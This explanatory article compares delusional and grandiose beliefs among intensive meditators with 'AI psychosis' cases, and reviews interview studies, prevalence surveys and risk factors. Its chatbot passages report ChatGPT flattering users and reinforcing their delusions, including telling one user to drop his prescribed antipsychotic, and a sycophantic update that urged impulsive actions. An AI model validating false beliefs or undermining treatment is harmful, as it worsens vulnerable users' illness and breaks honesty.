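# What research on meditation's adverse effects can teach chatbots about users with grandiose beliefs

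## Why compare troubled meditators with troubled chatbot users?

Some people who meditate intensively become distressed, feel that the world around them is unreal, or come to believe that they are enlightened or have a mission to save others. Buddhist texts have warned of such states for more than a thousand years, and clinicians have published case reports on them for decades. More recently, psychiatrists and journalists have described similar beliefs in some people who spend long hours talking with AI chatbots. Research on the chatbot cases is recent and limited, so the older work on meditators is one of the few sources of guidance.

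Two cases show how similar the two groups can be. A 23-year-old American with no history of mental illness was on his fourth ten-day meditation retreat. Around the eighth day, he had visions in which he had to sacrifice himself to save mankind. When a recorded evening lecture mentioned a tree, he took it as a personal message to go and sit under one and suffer as the Buddha had. *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a study of such beliefs among Western Buddhist meditators, describes his case at length. The beliefs faded over about six months, and he never received a diagnosis.

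The chatbot user was a student, also in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using OpenAI's ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it about self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, behaved more and more erratically, and entered a psychiatric ward. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Munkholm and Østergaard (2026) report that seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

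Readers could make too much of the likeness. Psychosis often begins between the late teens and the mid-twenties, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Both men were about that age, so an illness might have appeared anyway, and neither case can prove that the retreat or the chatbot caused it.

### The clinical terms

A delusion, in the standard American diagnostic manual, is a fixed belief that does not change in the light of conflicting evidence and that people of the same culture find implausible. Both halves of this definition cause difficulty. Fixity comes in degrees: the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that clinicians rate unusual ideas on a scale from 0 to 6, where 1 or 2 is typical of ordinary people, 3 to 5 is a problem but leaves some room for doubt, and only 6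 is a full delusion. (Girgis also holds that a belief which has reached complete conviction is irreversible and that medication can only manage it. The student's recovery is hard to square with this, though seven months is a short follow-up.)

The reference to culture is awkward too, because a belief in past lives, or in messages from a teacher without a body, can be normal in a traditional Buddhist setting but alarming in a Western clinic. *I was trying to save the world* therefore uses a wider term, delusion-like ideation. The term covers everything from passing odd ideas to full delusions and leaves open whether a given belief is a symptom.

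Both men had grandiosity, a false or greatly exaggerated belief in one's own importance, powers, mission or attainment. An idea of reference is the belief that ordinary events or remarks carry a message meant for oneself, as with the tree in the lecture. Some reference works, such as Encyclopedia.com in its entry *idea of reference*, use the term only for people who still recognise that the feeling comes from within, and call it a delusion of reference once that recognition is gone. The meditation researchers apply "ideas of reference" to the young man's beliefs even after he had lost that recognition, and this looser usage suits people whose certainty comes and goes.

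He lost the critical attitude, which is the ability to doubt an unusual experience and ask whether it is real. Clinicians also call this reality testing. He remembered thinking at first that his visions were "kind of crazy", but then, he said, "I lost the ability to realize that those things were just mental images."

Depersonalisation and derealisation can also be very frightening yet leave the critical attitude intact. Depersonalisation is the feeling of being detached from one's own self, body or thoughts, and derealisation is the feeling that the world is unreal, as if seen through fog or a glass wall. The psychiatrist David Spiegel writes in *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder* that about half of all people have felt one or the other at some time. Even people who have these feelings persistently know that they are only feelings, and Spiegel treats this awareness as what distinguishes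 their condition from psychosis.

Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, through delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or disorganised thought. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, usually with little need for sleep and often with grandiosity. According to ColumbiaDoctors' *Bipolar Disorder*, a diagnosis of mania requires an elevated or irritable mood that lasts at least a week and comes with three or more other signs, such as racing thoughts, unusual talkativeness or feeling rested after a few hours' sleep. A person can have either condition without the other, but the student had both. Lost sleep deserves attention in either setting because it can be a sign of mania, and NIMH lists it as a possible cause of psychosis.

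### "AI psychosis" as a label

Newspapers often call cases like the student's "AI psychosis", popular shorthand for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. No diagnostic manual contains the term. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that it doesn't fit neatly into any existing diagnostic category, because the published accounts mostly describe delusions, with far fewer hallucinations or disorders of thought than psychotic illness often involves. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the phrase only as a description. When the Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members in early 2026, most of the experts who replied rejected it as a separate diagnosis, though the survey drew only 97 responses (JMIR Publications, *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI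 Psychosis Survey Results*).

The larger problem with the label is that it doesn't specify what the chatbot did. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who treats psychosis, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients that never came. Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) describes four roles that he and two co-authors distinguish. A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, or an amplifier of an existing illness. It can be a co-author, when it and the user develop a story that pushes the user towards risky acts. Or it can be the object of the delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous thinks true catalysts are very rare.

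The student is a fair candidate for one, but the man in his thirties described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is not. ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, but this happened after he had taken a heavy dose of hallucinogenic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis. A headline could call both men victims of AI psychosis, but the difference matters for treatment. Torous expects that someone already developing schizophrenia would probably go on developing it even if the chatbot disappeared.

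### What happens on a retreat

The young meditator was on a course in the tradition of S.N. Goenka, a Burmese-born teacher of Vipassana, or "insight", meditation. The Global Vipassana Pagoda's *Course timetable* for these ten-day courses lists five and three-quarter hours of meditation between the lunch break and lights out at 9:30 p.m., in addition to the morning sittings. In the evening, students also listen to a recorded lecture by Goenka for an hour and a quarter.

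From the start until the morning of the last full day, students keep "noble silence" and may not communicate with one another, even by gesture or written note. They may speak to the managers and to the teacher, who sees students privately for an hour at midday and takes questions in the hall in the evening. Under the organisation's *Code of Discipline*, both occasions are for clarifying the technique and asking about the lectures. A frightened student can speak up, but a student who feels wonderful and thinks the technique is working better than anyone had promised has little reason to.

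The rules also require a student to "surrender himself completely" to the teacher and the technique for the length of the course, according to the Vipassana Research Institute's *Introduction to the Technique*. Students should take any doubts about the rules straight to the teacher or management. Volunteers run the courses, and their *Code of Discipline for New and Old Students* says they cannot properly care for people with serious mental disorders and does not recommend the course to such people.

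Theravāda Buddhism, the main form in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, describes a sequence of "insight knowledges" through which a meditator advances, some of them notoriously hard to go through. A student who knows this sequence can take a strange or even terrifying experience as a sign of progress. Buddhist traditions also warn against doing so too readily, as Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) recount in *The varieties of contemplative experience*. Theravāda teachers call certain blissful states "corruptions of insight" because meditators mistake them for genuine insight. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a classic text in East Asia, lists fifty deceptive experiences and warns particularly about pleasant ones that give a false sense of attainment.

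### How a chatbot keeps up a long conversation

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces a reply by predicting how the text it is given, called the context, is likely to continue, one word or part of a word at a time. Each time the user writes, the software passes the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. If fifty earlier messages have treated the user as the discoverer of a formula that will rescue Europe, those messages are part of the text the model has to continue. The context has a maximum length, so in a very long chat the software may drop or summarise the oldest parts.

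Many services have a memory feature that saves notes about the user, or finds passages from past chats, and inserts them into the context of new ones. The old belief may therefore carry over into a new conversation even if the user doesn't mention it.

Training shapes the tone of a chatbot's replies. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people compare or rate its answers, then adjust it towards the answers they preferred. People tend to like agreement, so a known result is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the truth. Olisaeloka and colleagues count personalisation and memory among the features that contribute to it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days of its release. The company admitted that the new version had aimed to please users to the point of "validating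 doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" (CNN, 2025).

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together while the user grows more confident in it. A man whom Michigan Public (2026) calls James had used ChatGPT much as he used Google before he came to believe it was alive and spent $900 on a computer in a secret attempt to free it from OpenAI. The belief is not always so plainly false, so looking only for bizarre statements would miss some users. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 paper on how AI behaviour can alter human belief, describes users who neglect food, sleep and other people while absorbed in a joint project that is immensely important to them but has no clearly delusional content.

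Everyone in the hall heard the same remark about a tree in Goenka's recorded lecture, and the young man had to supply the personal message himself. A chatbot's reply, however, is actually addressed to its user and may already contain the flattering interpretation.

### The Varieties of Contemplative Experience project

The Varieties of Contemplative Experience (VCE) project, an interview study led from Brown University, is the richest source on what happens to meditators like him. Between December 2010 and March 2016, the team interviewed 60 Western Buddhist practitioners, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions, and 32 experts (meditation teachers, or clinicians who used meditation in treatment). A follow-up study added eight practitioners and one expert from the Goenka tradition. *I was trying to save the world* is a later analysis of these interviews.

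Most interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours. The interviewers asked practitioners to describe their experiences without the technical vocabulary of their tradition, and asked separately how they and others, such as teachers, doctors and relatives, had interpreted those experiences. An appraisal is the meaning that a person or an authority gives to an experience. The same vision can be appraised as progress or as illness.

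A questionnaire then covered functional impairment, meaning a loss of the ability to work, communicate, care for oneself or carry on daily life. The team rated impairment as mild if a person lost less than a quarter of their usual functioning. It was moderate if they temporarily lost a quarter to a half or needed outpatient treatment, and severe if they lost more than half, the loss was lasting, or they needed a hospital stay.

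Lindahl and colleagues scored each practitioner on six criteria to judge whether meditation had played a part in their trouble. These included whether the trouble began during or after practice, whether it eased when the person practised less, and whether it returned when practice resumed. Practitioners had to meet only two of the six to be included, which corresponds to "possibly related" in the guidelines the team followed. This is a low bar, because someone who blamed meditation and whose trouble began on a retreat would meet it, although the team also excluded people whose experiences another cause could wholly explain.

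The project included practitioners only if they had had a challenging experience or a significant psychological or physical change that they linked to meditation. Teachers passed the project's contact details to students with notable or difficult experiences, and many of those students passed them on to fellow meditators. Recruiting this way is good for learning what such episodes are like and how people respond to them, but it can't show how often they happen, because any percentage from these interviews is a percentage of people selected for having had them.

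The team also turned away people who had had closely similar experiences before they learned to meditate, so the sample is poorly suited to showing how much an earlier illness raises the risk. The accounts depend on memory, too. The young man of the fourth retreat was 28 when he joined the study, five years after the events.

### The decision that both have to make

Meditation teachers have long had to decide when a student with an extraordinary belief needs help. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) examines how to tell religious experience from illness. If a teacher sends every student who has a vision to a psychiatrist, some will lose an experience that their tradition values and that was doing them no harm. But if the teacher welcomes every vision as progress, a student who is becoming psychotic will go without care.

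Chatbot companies now face the same decision for far more people. Shah and Morrin cite an automated analysis in which OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania.

Many users will be harder to assess than the student was. Travis Tanner, a 43-year-old mechanic in Idaho, told CNN that conversations with ChatGPT had led him to God. The chatbot had called him a "spark bearer", and he believed it was his mission to "awaken others". His wife feared that he was losing his grip on reality. Tanner said that he was not psychotic, that he was calmer and a better father, and that if believing in God counted as losing touch with reality, a lot of people had done so. A teacher on a retreat could watch him for several days and talk to those around him. The company has his conversations, and the question is how much of what teachers and researchers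 have learned can help it judge his condition from those.

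## How often does meditation cause distress, and who is at risk?

Estimates of how many meditators experience adverse effects range from under 4% to nearly 80%, largely because researchers differed in how they looked for these effects and what they counted. In 2020, Farias and colleagues pooled more than four decades of meditation studies and found an overall rate of 8.3%. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021) note in *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* that the rate in those studies was 3.7% for experiments, such as randomised trials, and 33.2% for observational studies, in which researchers question people who were meditating anyway.

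The low figure comes from randomised trials, which ought to be the better design. They assign people by chance to meditate or not, so they can show whether meditation caused a problem. But this works only if someone records the problems, and more than 80% of the trials in one review of mindfulness courses published no statement about adverse effects.

### Waiting for complaints

According to Lindahl and colleagues, more than three-quarters of meditation studies use passive monitoring, which relies on participants to volunteer any difficulties. In active monitoring, researchers ask every participant about specific problems, usually from a list. People seldom complain about a treatment to those who provide it, partly out of deference and partly because they sense what the researchers hope to hear. Lindahl and colleagues cite an estimate that passive monitoring undercounts adverse effects more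 than twentyfold.

The twentyfold estimate is rough and comes from earlier research. In Farias's review, the gap between surveys and trials is only about ninefold, and some of it probably reflects the time covered, since surveys often ask about a lifetime of practice and many trials last only weeks. The estimate is a good reason to distrust a trial that reports almost no problems, but it is too rough to justify multiplying that trial's result by twenty.

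Even a direct question can miss many adverse effects if it is the only one asked and is too general. In 2021, Willoughby Britton, one of the VCE researchers, published a trial with colleagues involving about a hundred people with depression or persistently low mood. Participants took an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with techniques from talking therapy, or a variant of it. Three months later, interviewers asked them about any unusual, unexpected, unpleasant or challenging experiences, then went through 44 specific ones. After each "yes", they asked how long the experience had lasted, whether it was pleasant, how it had affected the person's life and whether meditation had caused it. *Development and Validation of the Inventory of Meditation Experiences (IME)* (2024) cites this trial as evidence that single questions can miss up to 70%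 of adverse effects.

### How the definition moves the figure

Three studies applied several definitions to the same people, so they show how the definition affects the reported rate. The first is Britton's trial. In the second, Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 434 Americans who had tried meditation at least once. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and aimed to match the US population in age, gender and race. The largest study, *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (Van Dam, Targett and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 886 American meditators.

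| What the researchers counted | Van Dam and colleagues | Goldberg and colleagues | Britton's trial, as reported by Canby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unusual or unintended experience | 96.6% | – | 83% |
| Any adverse effect, from a list | 58.4% or 78.3%, depending on the list | 50.0% | 58% |
| A "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experience, from one question | 31.4% | 32.3% | – |
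| Some effect on daily functioning | 9.1% | 10.6% | 37% |
| Such an effect lasting a month or more | – | 1.2% | 6% |

Van Dam and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, in 2022. They screened more than 3,000 people and used quotas to get a mix of mindfulness, mantra and spiritual meditators, and of beginners (up to 100 hours of lifetime practice), intermediates and advanced practitioners (more than 1,000 hours). The final sample was close to the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, but the quotas made it far more experienced than the average person who has tried meditating. Half the participants had practised for at least 284 hours, and 28% had been on a retreat, compared with 7% in Goldberg's sample.

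The figure of 58.4% includes people whose experiences were mild. It counts anyone who had ever had, even to a slight degree, one of the inventory's ten "disabling" experiences during or after meditation. These include anxiety, irritability, muddled thinking and difficulty connecting with other people. The higher figure of 78.3% comes from a second checklist, nearly the same as the one that gave Goldberg and colleagues 50%. Van Dam and colleagues again counted slight experiences, whereas the mildest answer other than "never" in Goldberg and colleagues' version was that the problem had lasted "a few days to 1 week".

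The two surveys' estimates are much closer for impairment, at 9.1% and 10.6%, although they sampled quite different meditators. Most of the impairment in Goldberg's sample was mild and brief. Seven per cent of the whole sample said meditation had "somewhat" impaired their functioning, and one person said "severely". Only five people were impaired for a month or longer. Britton's 37% is much higher partly because it includes any experience that led someone to take countermeasures or change their behaviour, and partly because interviewers asked depressed people about many experiences in turn.

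Van Dam's survey might understate the serious cases because the team removed 159 respondents whose combinations of answers were statistically extreme. This is a normal way to exclude people who click at random, but it could also exclude people whose experiences really were extreme.

Small changes of wording matter as well. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, analysed two trials of a meditation app. In the first, 27.9% of 315 distressed students reported challenging, difficult or distressing experiences that they put down to meditating. For the second trial, the researchers dropped "challenging" and "difficult" from the question, reasoning that learning a musical instrument is both of those without being harmful. This time only 10.1% of 396 distressed adults said yes. (The second group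 also differed in age and used the app for four weeks instead of two, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.)

The figure is lower still when researchers ask people for an overall judgment. In *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2020), about two-thirds of the schoolteachers and students surveyed reported unpleasant experiences during an eight-week course. Only 2% to 7% thought the course had left them worse off in any way than they would have been without it.

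These surveys have a more basic limitation for studying grandiose beliefs, because an experience usually has to feel bad to count as adverse. In the 886-person sample, 71% had become deeply aware of their life purpose, goals or priorities, and 57% had felt incredible insight or understanding. They mostly rated these experiences as pleasant, and the inventory classes both as "enabling". That is probably right for most people, but a meditator who has joyfully concluded that he is enlightened could give the same answers, so the surveys can't show how common such beliefs are. Satisfaction with meditation doesn't indicate whether someone had an adverse effect either. In Goldberg's survey, 88% of those who had one were glad to have meditated, almost the same share as in the whole sample.

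### Does the meditation cause it?

In all of these surveys, respondents judged for themselves whether meditation had caused their distress. Anxious people can feel distressed whether or not they meditate, and more than 40% of Van Dam's sample scored in the range that suggests a current mental disorder. Only a comparison with people who aren't meditating can show how much of the distress would have happened anyway.

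In the largest such comparison, *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,049 people in the United States and Britain either to a five- or ten-minute recorded meditation or to using the internet as they normally would for the same time. Afterwards, 4.1% of the whole sample reported a distressing experience. The meditators were no more likely to report one than the internet users, and fewer of them ended in a noticeably worse mood.

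Beloborodova and colleagues made a weaker comparison in their second trial. Sixteen participants had listened to the app's lessons but never meditated, and another 31 had done only a five-minute introduction. These people reported adverse experiences about as often as those who had meditated properly. The researchers take this as a sign that meditation did not cause the experiences. But the participants chose for themselves whether to meditate, and the comparison groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result. Among more than 2,000 people on mindfulness courses, symptoms worsened no more often than among people on a waiting list.

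This evidence is fairly reassuring about apps and weekly classes, but we can infer little from it about retreats. Nobody in Simonsson's trial meditated for more than ten minutes. Beloborodova and colleagues excluded experienced meditators from both of their trials, and people with a history of psychosis or mania from the second. Meditation could also make a few people worse while preventing distress in others, and the group averages could still be equal.

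The classic figures for retreats are from 1992, when Shapiro asked people on an intensive Vipassana retreat specifically about bad effects. Lindahl and colleagues report that 63% had at least one, and 7.4% had effects bad enough to make them stop meditating. They also report that one person was hospitalized with psychosis, but a single case in one study can't establish a rate.

Published research can't establish how often meditation leads to psychosis. The evidence that it can do so consists of case reports and a few reviews, according to *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees' Experiences (MTTE)*, which also notes that about 18% of the adverse events in Farias's review were psychotic or delusional symptoms. That figure is a share of reported problems, not of meditators, and researchers are much more likely to report a psychotic episode than a bad mood. Mild psychotic-like experiences are also common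 in the general population. *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences* cites a finding that more than a quarter of people have had at least one, such as a fleeting hallucination or an odd belief.

### Feeling unreal

Depersonalisation and derealisation are common among meditators. In Goldberg's survey, 20% had felt "disconnected from everything" as a result of meditating. In the 886-person sample, 28% had felt outside their body or at a distance from it, and 21% had lost the sense of having a self. On average, people rated such experiences as neutral, but ratings ranged from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant.

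The wide range makes more sense given what many meditators are trying to do. Many Buddhist traditions teach that the self is an illusion, and a student who watches thoughts come and go is supposed to stop identifying with them. One advanced meditator described talking to someone when "it felt like I wasn't doing the talking". Another recalled that "a certain calmness pervaded everything". A patient in a clinic might describe the first experience in the same words but be frightened by it.

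*A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people whose experiences had begun with meditation with 61 whose experiences had other triggers, mostly stress, anxiety, trauma or depression. The two groups' scores on a standard depersonalisation questionnaire did not differ significantly, and most people in both groups scored above the level that suggests a disorder. But the meditation group rated their experiences as more pleasant, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant), compared with 3.0 for the other group. They were also much more likely to find the experience mystical.

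However, about three-quarters of the meditators reported at least some unpleasantness. When Pons and colleagues looked only at people with high depersonalisation scores, the two groups no longer differed significantly in fear, despair and similar emotions. A strong episode can apparently be hard to bear even for someone who has practised for years with this goal in mind.

Beginners have these experiences too. The median participant had meditated for 175 hours before the first episode, but one had meditated for only five, and most had never been on a retreat. Of the 44 meditators who answered questions about timing, 25 said that at least one of the changes had become permanent, though some of them may have welcomed it. Pons and colleagues specifically recruited people who had had such experiences, partly through meditation newsletters and forums, so these numbers don't measure how common the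 experiences are. They also didn't ask whether participants had learned to meditate within Buddhism or another tradition, so it's unclear how much the teaching, rather than the technique, makes the experience pleasant.

The American Psychiatric Association accepts that depersonalization and derealization can be part of meditative practice and should not count as a disorder in certain cultural contexts, as Duran's *Between Enlightenment and Madness* (2022) notes. *Depersonalization Disorder/Derealization Disorder* (2015) advises clinicians not to diagnose the disorder if the symptoms occur only during meditation or trance. By contrast, people with the disorder usually find the feelings uncontrollable, distressing and impairing, according to Pons and colleagues' summary of the association's diagnostic manual.

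Control is therefore a large part of the difference. A meditator who brings on a sense of unreality during a sitting and comes out of it afterwards does not have the disorder. If the feeling later comes on unprompted at work and won't go away, a clinician has reason to consider the diagnosis, even though the meditator first brought it on deliberately.

### Risk factors in the person

Lindahl and colleagues sorted what the VCE interviewees said into 26 "influencing factors" in four groups: the practitioner, the practice, relationships, and health behaviours such as sleep and diet. The *Influencing Factors* page from Cheetah House, a support organisation for meditators in difficulty, reprints the team's warning that the list reflects the interviewees' views and that testing those views would take controlled research. The list is sometimes mistaken for a set of established risk factors. Surveys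 now support some of the factors, while others still rest on opinion.

Psychological vulnerability is the best-supported risk factor. Van Dam and colleagues used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic was associated with the outcome when the others were held constant. Psychological distress, psychoticism, unusual beliefs and having been on a retreat were each associated with more unusual experiences and adverse effects. Psychoticism here is a personality trait, a tendency towards odd perceptions and ways of thinking, and most people who score high on it do not have psychosis.

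These correlations come from a single survey, and the order of events is uncertain. Experiences in meditation might have led to the unusual beliefs. The correlations are also partly circular, because the scale for unusual beliefs includes questions about unusual experiences. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, the protocol for a study that will follow meditators over time, cites faulty memory and self-selection as reasons why one-off surveys are not enough.

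Other studies make a link with earlier mental illness more credible. *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* surveyed 1,370 regular meditators and found that 22% had had particularly unpleasant experiences, which were more likely in people with a pre-existing mental illness. Beloborodova and colleagues measured students' depression, anxiety and loneliness before anyone opened the app, so these measurements came before any adverse experiences with it. Students who began with more depression, anxiety or loneliness later reported adverse experiences more often. An increase of one standard deviation in depression, roughly the gap between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile, was associated with 2.4 times the odds of more frequent adverse experiences. This is still a correlation, since depressed students might have had a worse fortnight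 even without the app.

Childhood trauma is the other risk factor with repeated support. In Goldberg's survey, people who had experienced more kinds of childhood adversity reported more adverse effects and more impairment. The correlation was weak (0.19), with differences in adversity accounting for only about 4% of the differences in adverse effects. In *Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes*, Canby, Cosby and colleagues (2025) used data from Britton's trial to study more serious consequences. Each additional point on a five-point scale of childhood emotional abuse multiplied the odds of a bad effect lasting over a month by about 2.6. Only five people had such an effect, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to more than 6.

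For example, one participant with a history of sexual abuse felt trapped during an exercise that asked her to focus on her hands, and she had to stop.

Canby's data come from Britton's trial, but the finding about trauma is also a correlation. Researchers can't randomly assign childhood trauma, and everyone in the trial meditated, so it can't show how traumatised people would have fared without meditation. In a smaller trial with a waiting list, people with more childhood trauma did worse in both groups. Canby and colleagues also point to earlier trials in which people with a history of childhood trauma, but no current depression, benefited more than others from mindfulness-based cognitive therapy to prevent relapse. Trauma therefore seems to justify extra care, but not turning away everyone who has experienced it.

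None of these factors comes close to predicting who will have trouble. Simonsson and colleagues trained machine-learning models on a broad set of characteristics that participants had reported beforehand, including personality, mental health and meditation experience. When given a person who later had a distressing experience and one who did not, the better model ranked the first as higher risk 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The closest evidence on delusional beliefs is a comparison of meditators in the VCE sample who had them with those who did not.

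### Hours, intensity and effort

The evidence is mixed on whether more meditation leads to more harm, as it should if meditation is the cause. In Goldberg's survey, people with more lifetime hours of practice reported slightly more adverse effects but were no more likely to report impairment. In the 886-person sample, people who had practised for more years had slightly fewer disabling experiences. This might mean that people learn to cope, but it could equally mean that those who had bad experiences quit early.

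The length of a session may matter more than the total. People in the same sample who sat for longer at a time reported more distortions of self and reality, though again the correlation was weak. In Simonsson's randomised trial, the odds of reporting a distressing experience were about 40% higher after ten minutes than after five. This is the only experimental evidence on dose here, and the effect may not be specific to meditation, because the analysis appears to include the people who were using the internet. Ten minutes of news would also offer more chances of distress than five. Among Beloborodova's students, who mostly practised for about 20 minutes a day for two weeks, the amount of practice made no difference.

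The evidence that intensive practice is a risk factor is stronger, but still correlational. Retreat attendance was one of Van Dam's four predictors. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* reports that difficulties began during or shortly after a retreat for 72% of the VCE interviewees. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their total practice took place on retreats, and 60% of them were meditation teachers, who presumably attend many. Goldberg and colleagues found only a weak link between retreats and impairment, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of factors they had tested, but only 30 people in their sample had ever attended a retreat.

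There is only opinion on the role of effort and striving. VCE interviewees thought that some motivations and goals were harmful, that some people practised incorrectly, and that intensive practice was riskier for certain personalities. Teachers and clinicians also often described difficulties as a necessary stage that the student would get through by continuing. These explanations are hard to test, and they conveniently leave no way for the method itself to be at fault. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, Van Dam says instead that when meditation isn't working, the person may be doing nothing wrong and may just be a bad match for it.

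### Retreat conditions

Students on a residential retreat like the young Goenka meditator's meditate for many hours, keep silent and have little to look at or do between sittings. The VCE interviewees commonly described this silence and isolation as a risk factor, and some said they had to leave before they improved. They also said that too little sleep, poor diet and lack of exercise often came before a destabilising experience. Cheetah House lists recreational drugs as another risk, although a few interviewees thought earlier drug experiences had prepared them for what happened in meditation.

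This evidence all comes from the accounts of meditators, teachers and clinicians. Surveys offer indirect support for the role of isolation. Lonelier people reported more adverse effects in Goldberg's sample, and *Unwanted effects*, an online survey of 342 practitioners, found that problems were more frequent in people practising alone. Goldberg and colleagues also found more impairment among people who had first learned from an app and may have had no teacher to ask, but only 17 people in the sample had started that way. Neither survey required respondents to be on a retreat, and loneliness at home differs from spending ten days in silence among other people. Interviewees also named absent or unsympathetic teachers as a separate risk.

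A survey that records only whether someone has been on a retreat cannot show which condition causes harm, because the silence, early mornings and long sittings occur together. Separating their effects would require a trial that varied each condition independently, for example by giving some retreatants more sleep or time to talk while keeping the hours of meditation the same.

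## What grandiose and other delusional beliefs do meditators report?

Interviews are better than surveys at separating a sound insight from a false belief, because the meditator explains what the insight was. *I was trying to save the world*, the October 2025 analysis of the VCE interviews, found that 33 of the 68 practitioners (49%) described at least one delusion-like belief that they linked to meditation. Two of the researchers reviewed every passage describing such a belief and sorted the beliefs into eight types.

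| Type of belief | Practitioners (of 33) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special knowledge | 13 | While chanting, a woman felt that a teacher had entered her and was showing her how to do the practice. |
| Death or dying | 9 | Lying in bed, one practitioner had an unshakeable feeling of being dead. |
| Danger from others | 8 | One feared brainwashing and thought people were "trying to steal my brain". |
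| Grandiosity | 7 | One felt certain on retreat of having a wonderful plan for work, then wondered afterwards, "What was I thinking?" |
| General paranoia | 7 | To one, every sound in the meditation hall meant that something bad was about to happen. |
| Being controlled | 5 | One felt an energy with "a will of its own" that wanted the body to move and make sounds. |
| Ideas of reference | 5 | One looked up a number on Google, found that it had a religious meaning and took it as heralding enlightenment. |
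| Misidentification | 2 | One threw water in a teacher's face, believing she belonged to a "black Tantric plot". |

Sixteen of the 33 reported a single type, and one person reported six. Seven people also had beliefs that fitted none of the eight.

The 49% includes people who were not deluded in the clinical sense. The person who felt dead also said, "I knew I wasn't dead", and the grandiose plan for work collapsed as soon as the retreat ended. The study cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of people outside psychiatric care have some thinking of this kind. The 49% also comes from a group selected for having had difficulties or marked changes, and the team counted only the beliefs that these people happened to mention.

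### Grandiosity, knowledge and fear

The study counted grandiosity in seven of 33 people, but it counted special knowledge separately, and clinicians often treat a belief in one's own extraordinary knowledge as a form of grandiosity. The study's most common pairs of beliefs were each shared by three or more people, and grandiosity with special knowledge is not among them. At most two people therefore had both, so 18 to 20 of the 33 had at least one. Some of their beliefs would not strike most people as grandiose, such as one practitioner's belief that they could "feel what was happening to other people in other locations". Still, beliefs about being exceptional in some way were probably the most common kind in the sample.

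Grandiosity occurred most often with fear of other people. Four of the seven grandiose practitioners also believed others meant them harm, where chance alone would produce one or two. The numbers are too small to be sure of the link, but the interviews suggest how the two beliefs might be connected. The practitioner who threw the water thought the teacher and the head of the centre were in the plot, and was trying to save the world from it. Another believed a higher state of consciousness was near but worried about malicious visitors: "at the same time that I was getting high, I was very paranoid".

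Three people combined grandiosity with ideas of reference, and three combined it with beliefs about death.

Much of the content was recognisably Buddhist. Grandiose practitioners typically believed that they were enlightened, a Buddha or a messiah, or that they had a part in a supernatural struggle between good and evil. Beliefs about death were also far more common than in psychiatric clinics, where fewer than 1% of patients with psychosis believe that they are dead, although most of the practitioners' beliefs about death did not closely resemble that delusion. The researchers suggest that these beliefs were more common because Buddhist practice draws attention to mortality.

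### How long the beliefs lasted and what followed

For six of the 33, the belief stayed within meditation and passed without psychiatric treatment. Some people dismissed such beliefs as "retreat mind", the odd thinking that experienced meditators expect on a retreat. For the other 27 (82%), the belief continued outside formal practice. Twenty-two of the 33 (67%) were distressed or had some disruption to their behaviour and daily functioning.

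Doctors prescribed antipsychotic drugs to nine people (27%), and four (12%) were hospitalized. Six received a psychiatric diagnosis, and eight left their retreat or had to leave. The paper's discussion section instead gives 11 people on antipsychotics, five hospitalized and eight diagnosed, without explaining the difference. Sixteen people said they kept meditating, and only three said they stopped.

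These figures could be too low, because the team recorded only the consequences that people mentioned. An interview study also can't include anyone who died, and the researchers note that some meditators have killed themselves after delusional episodes.

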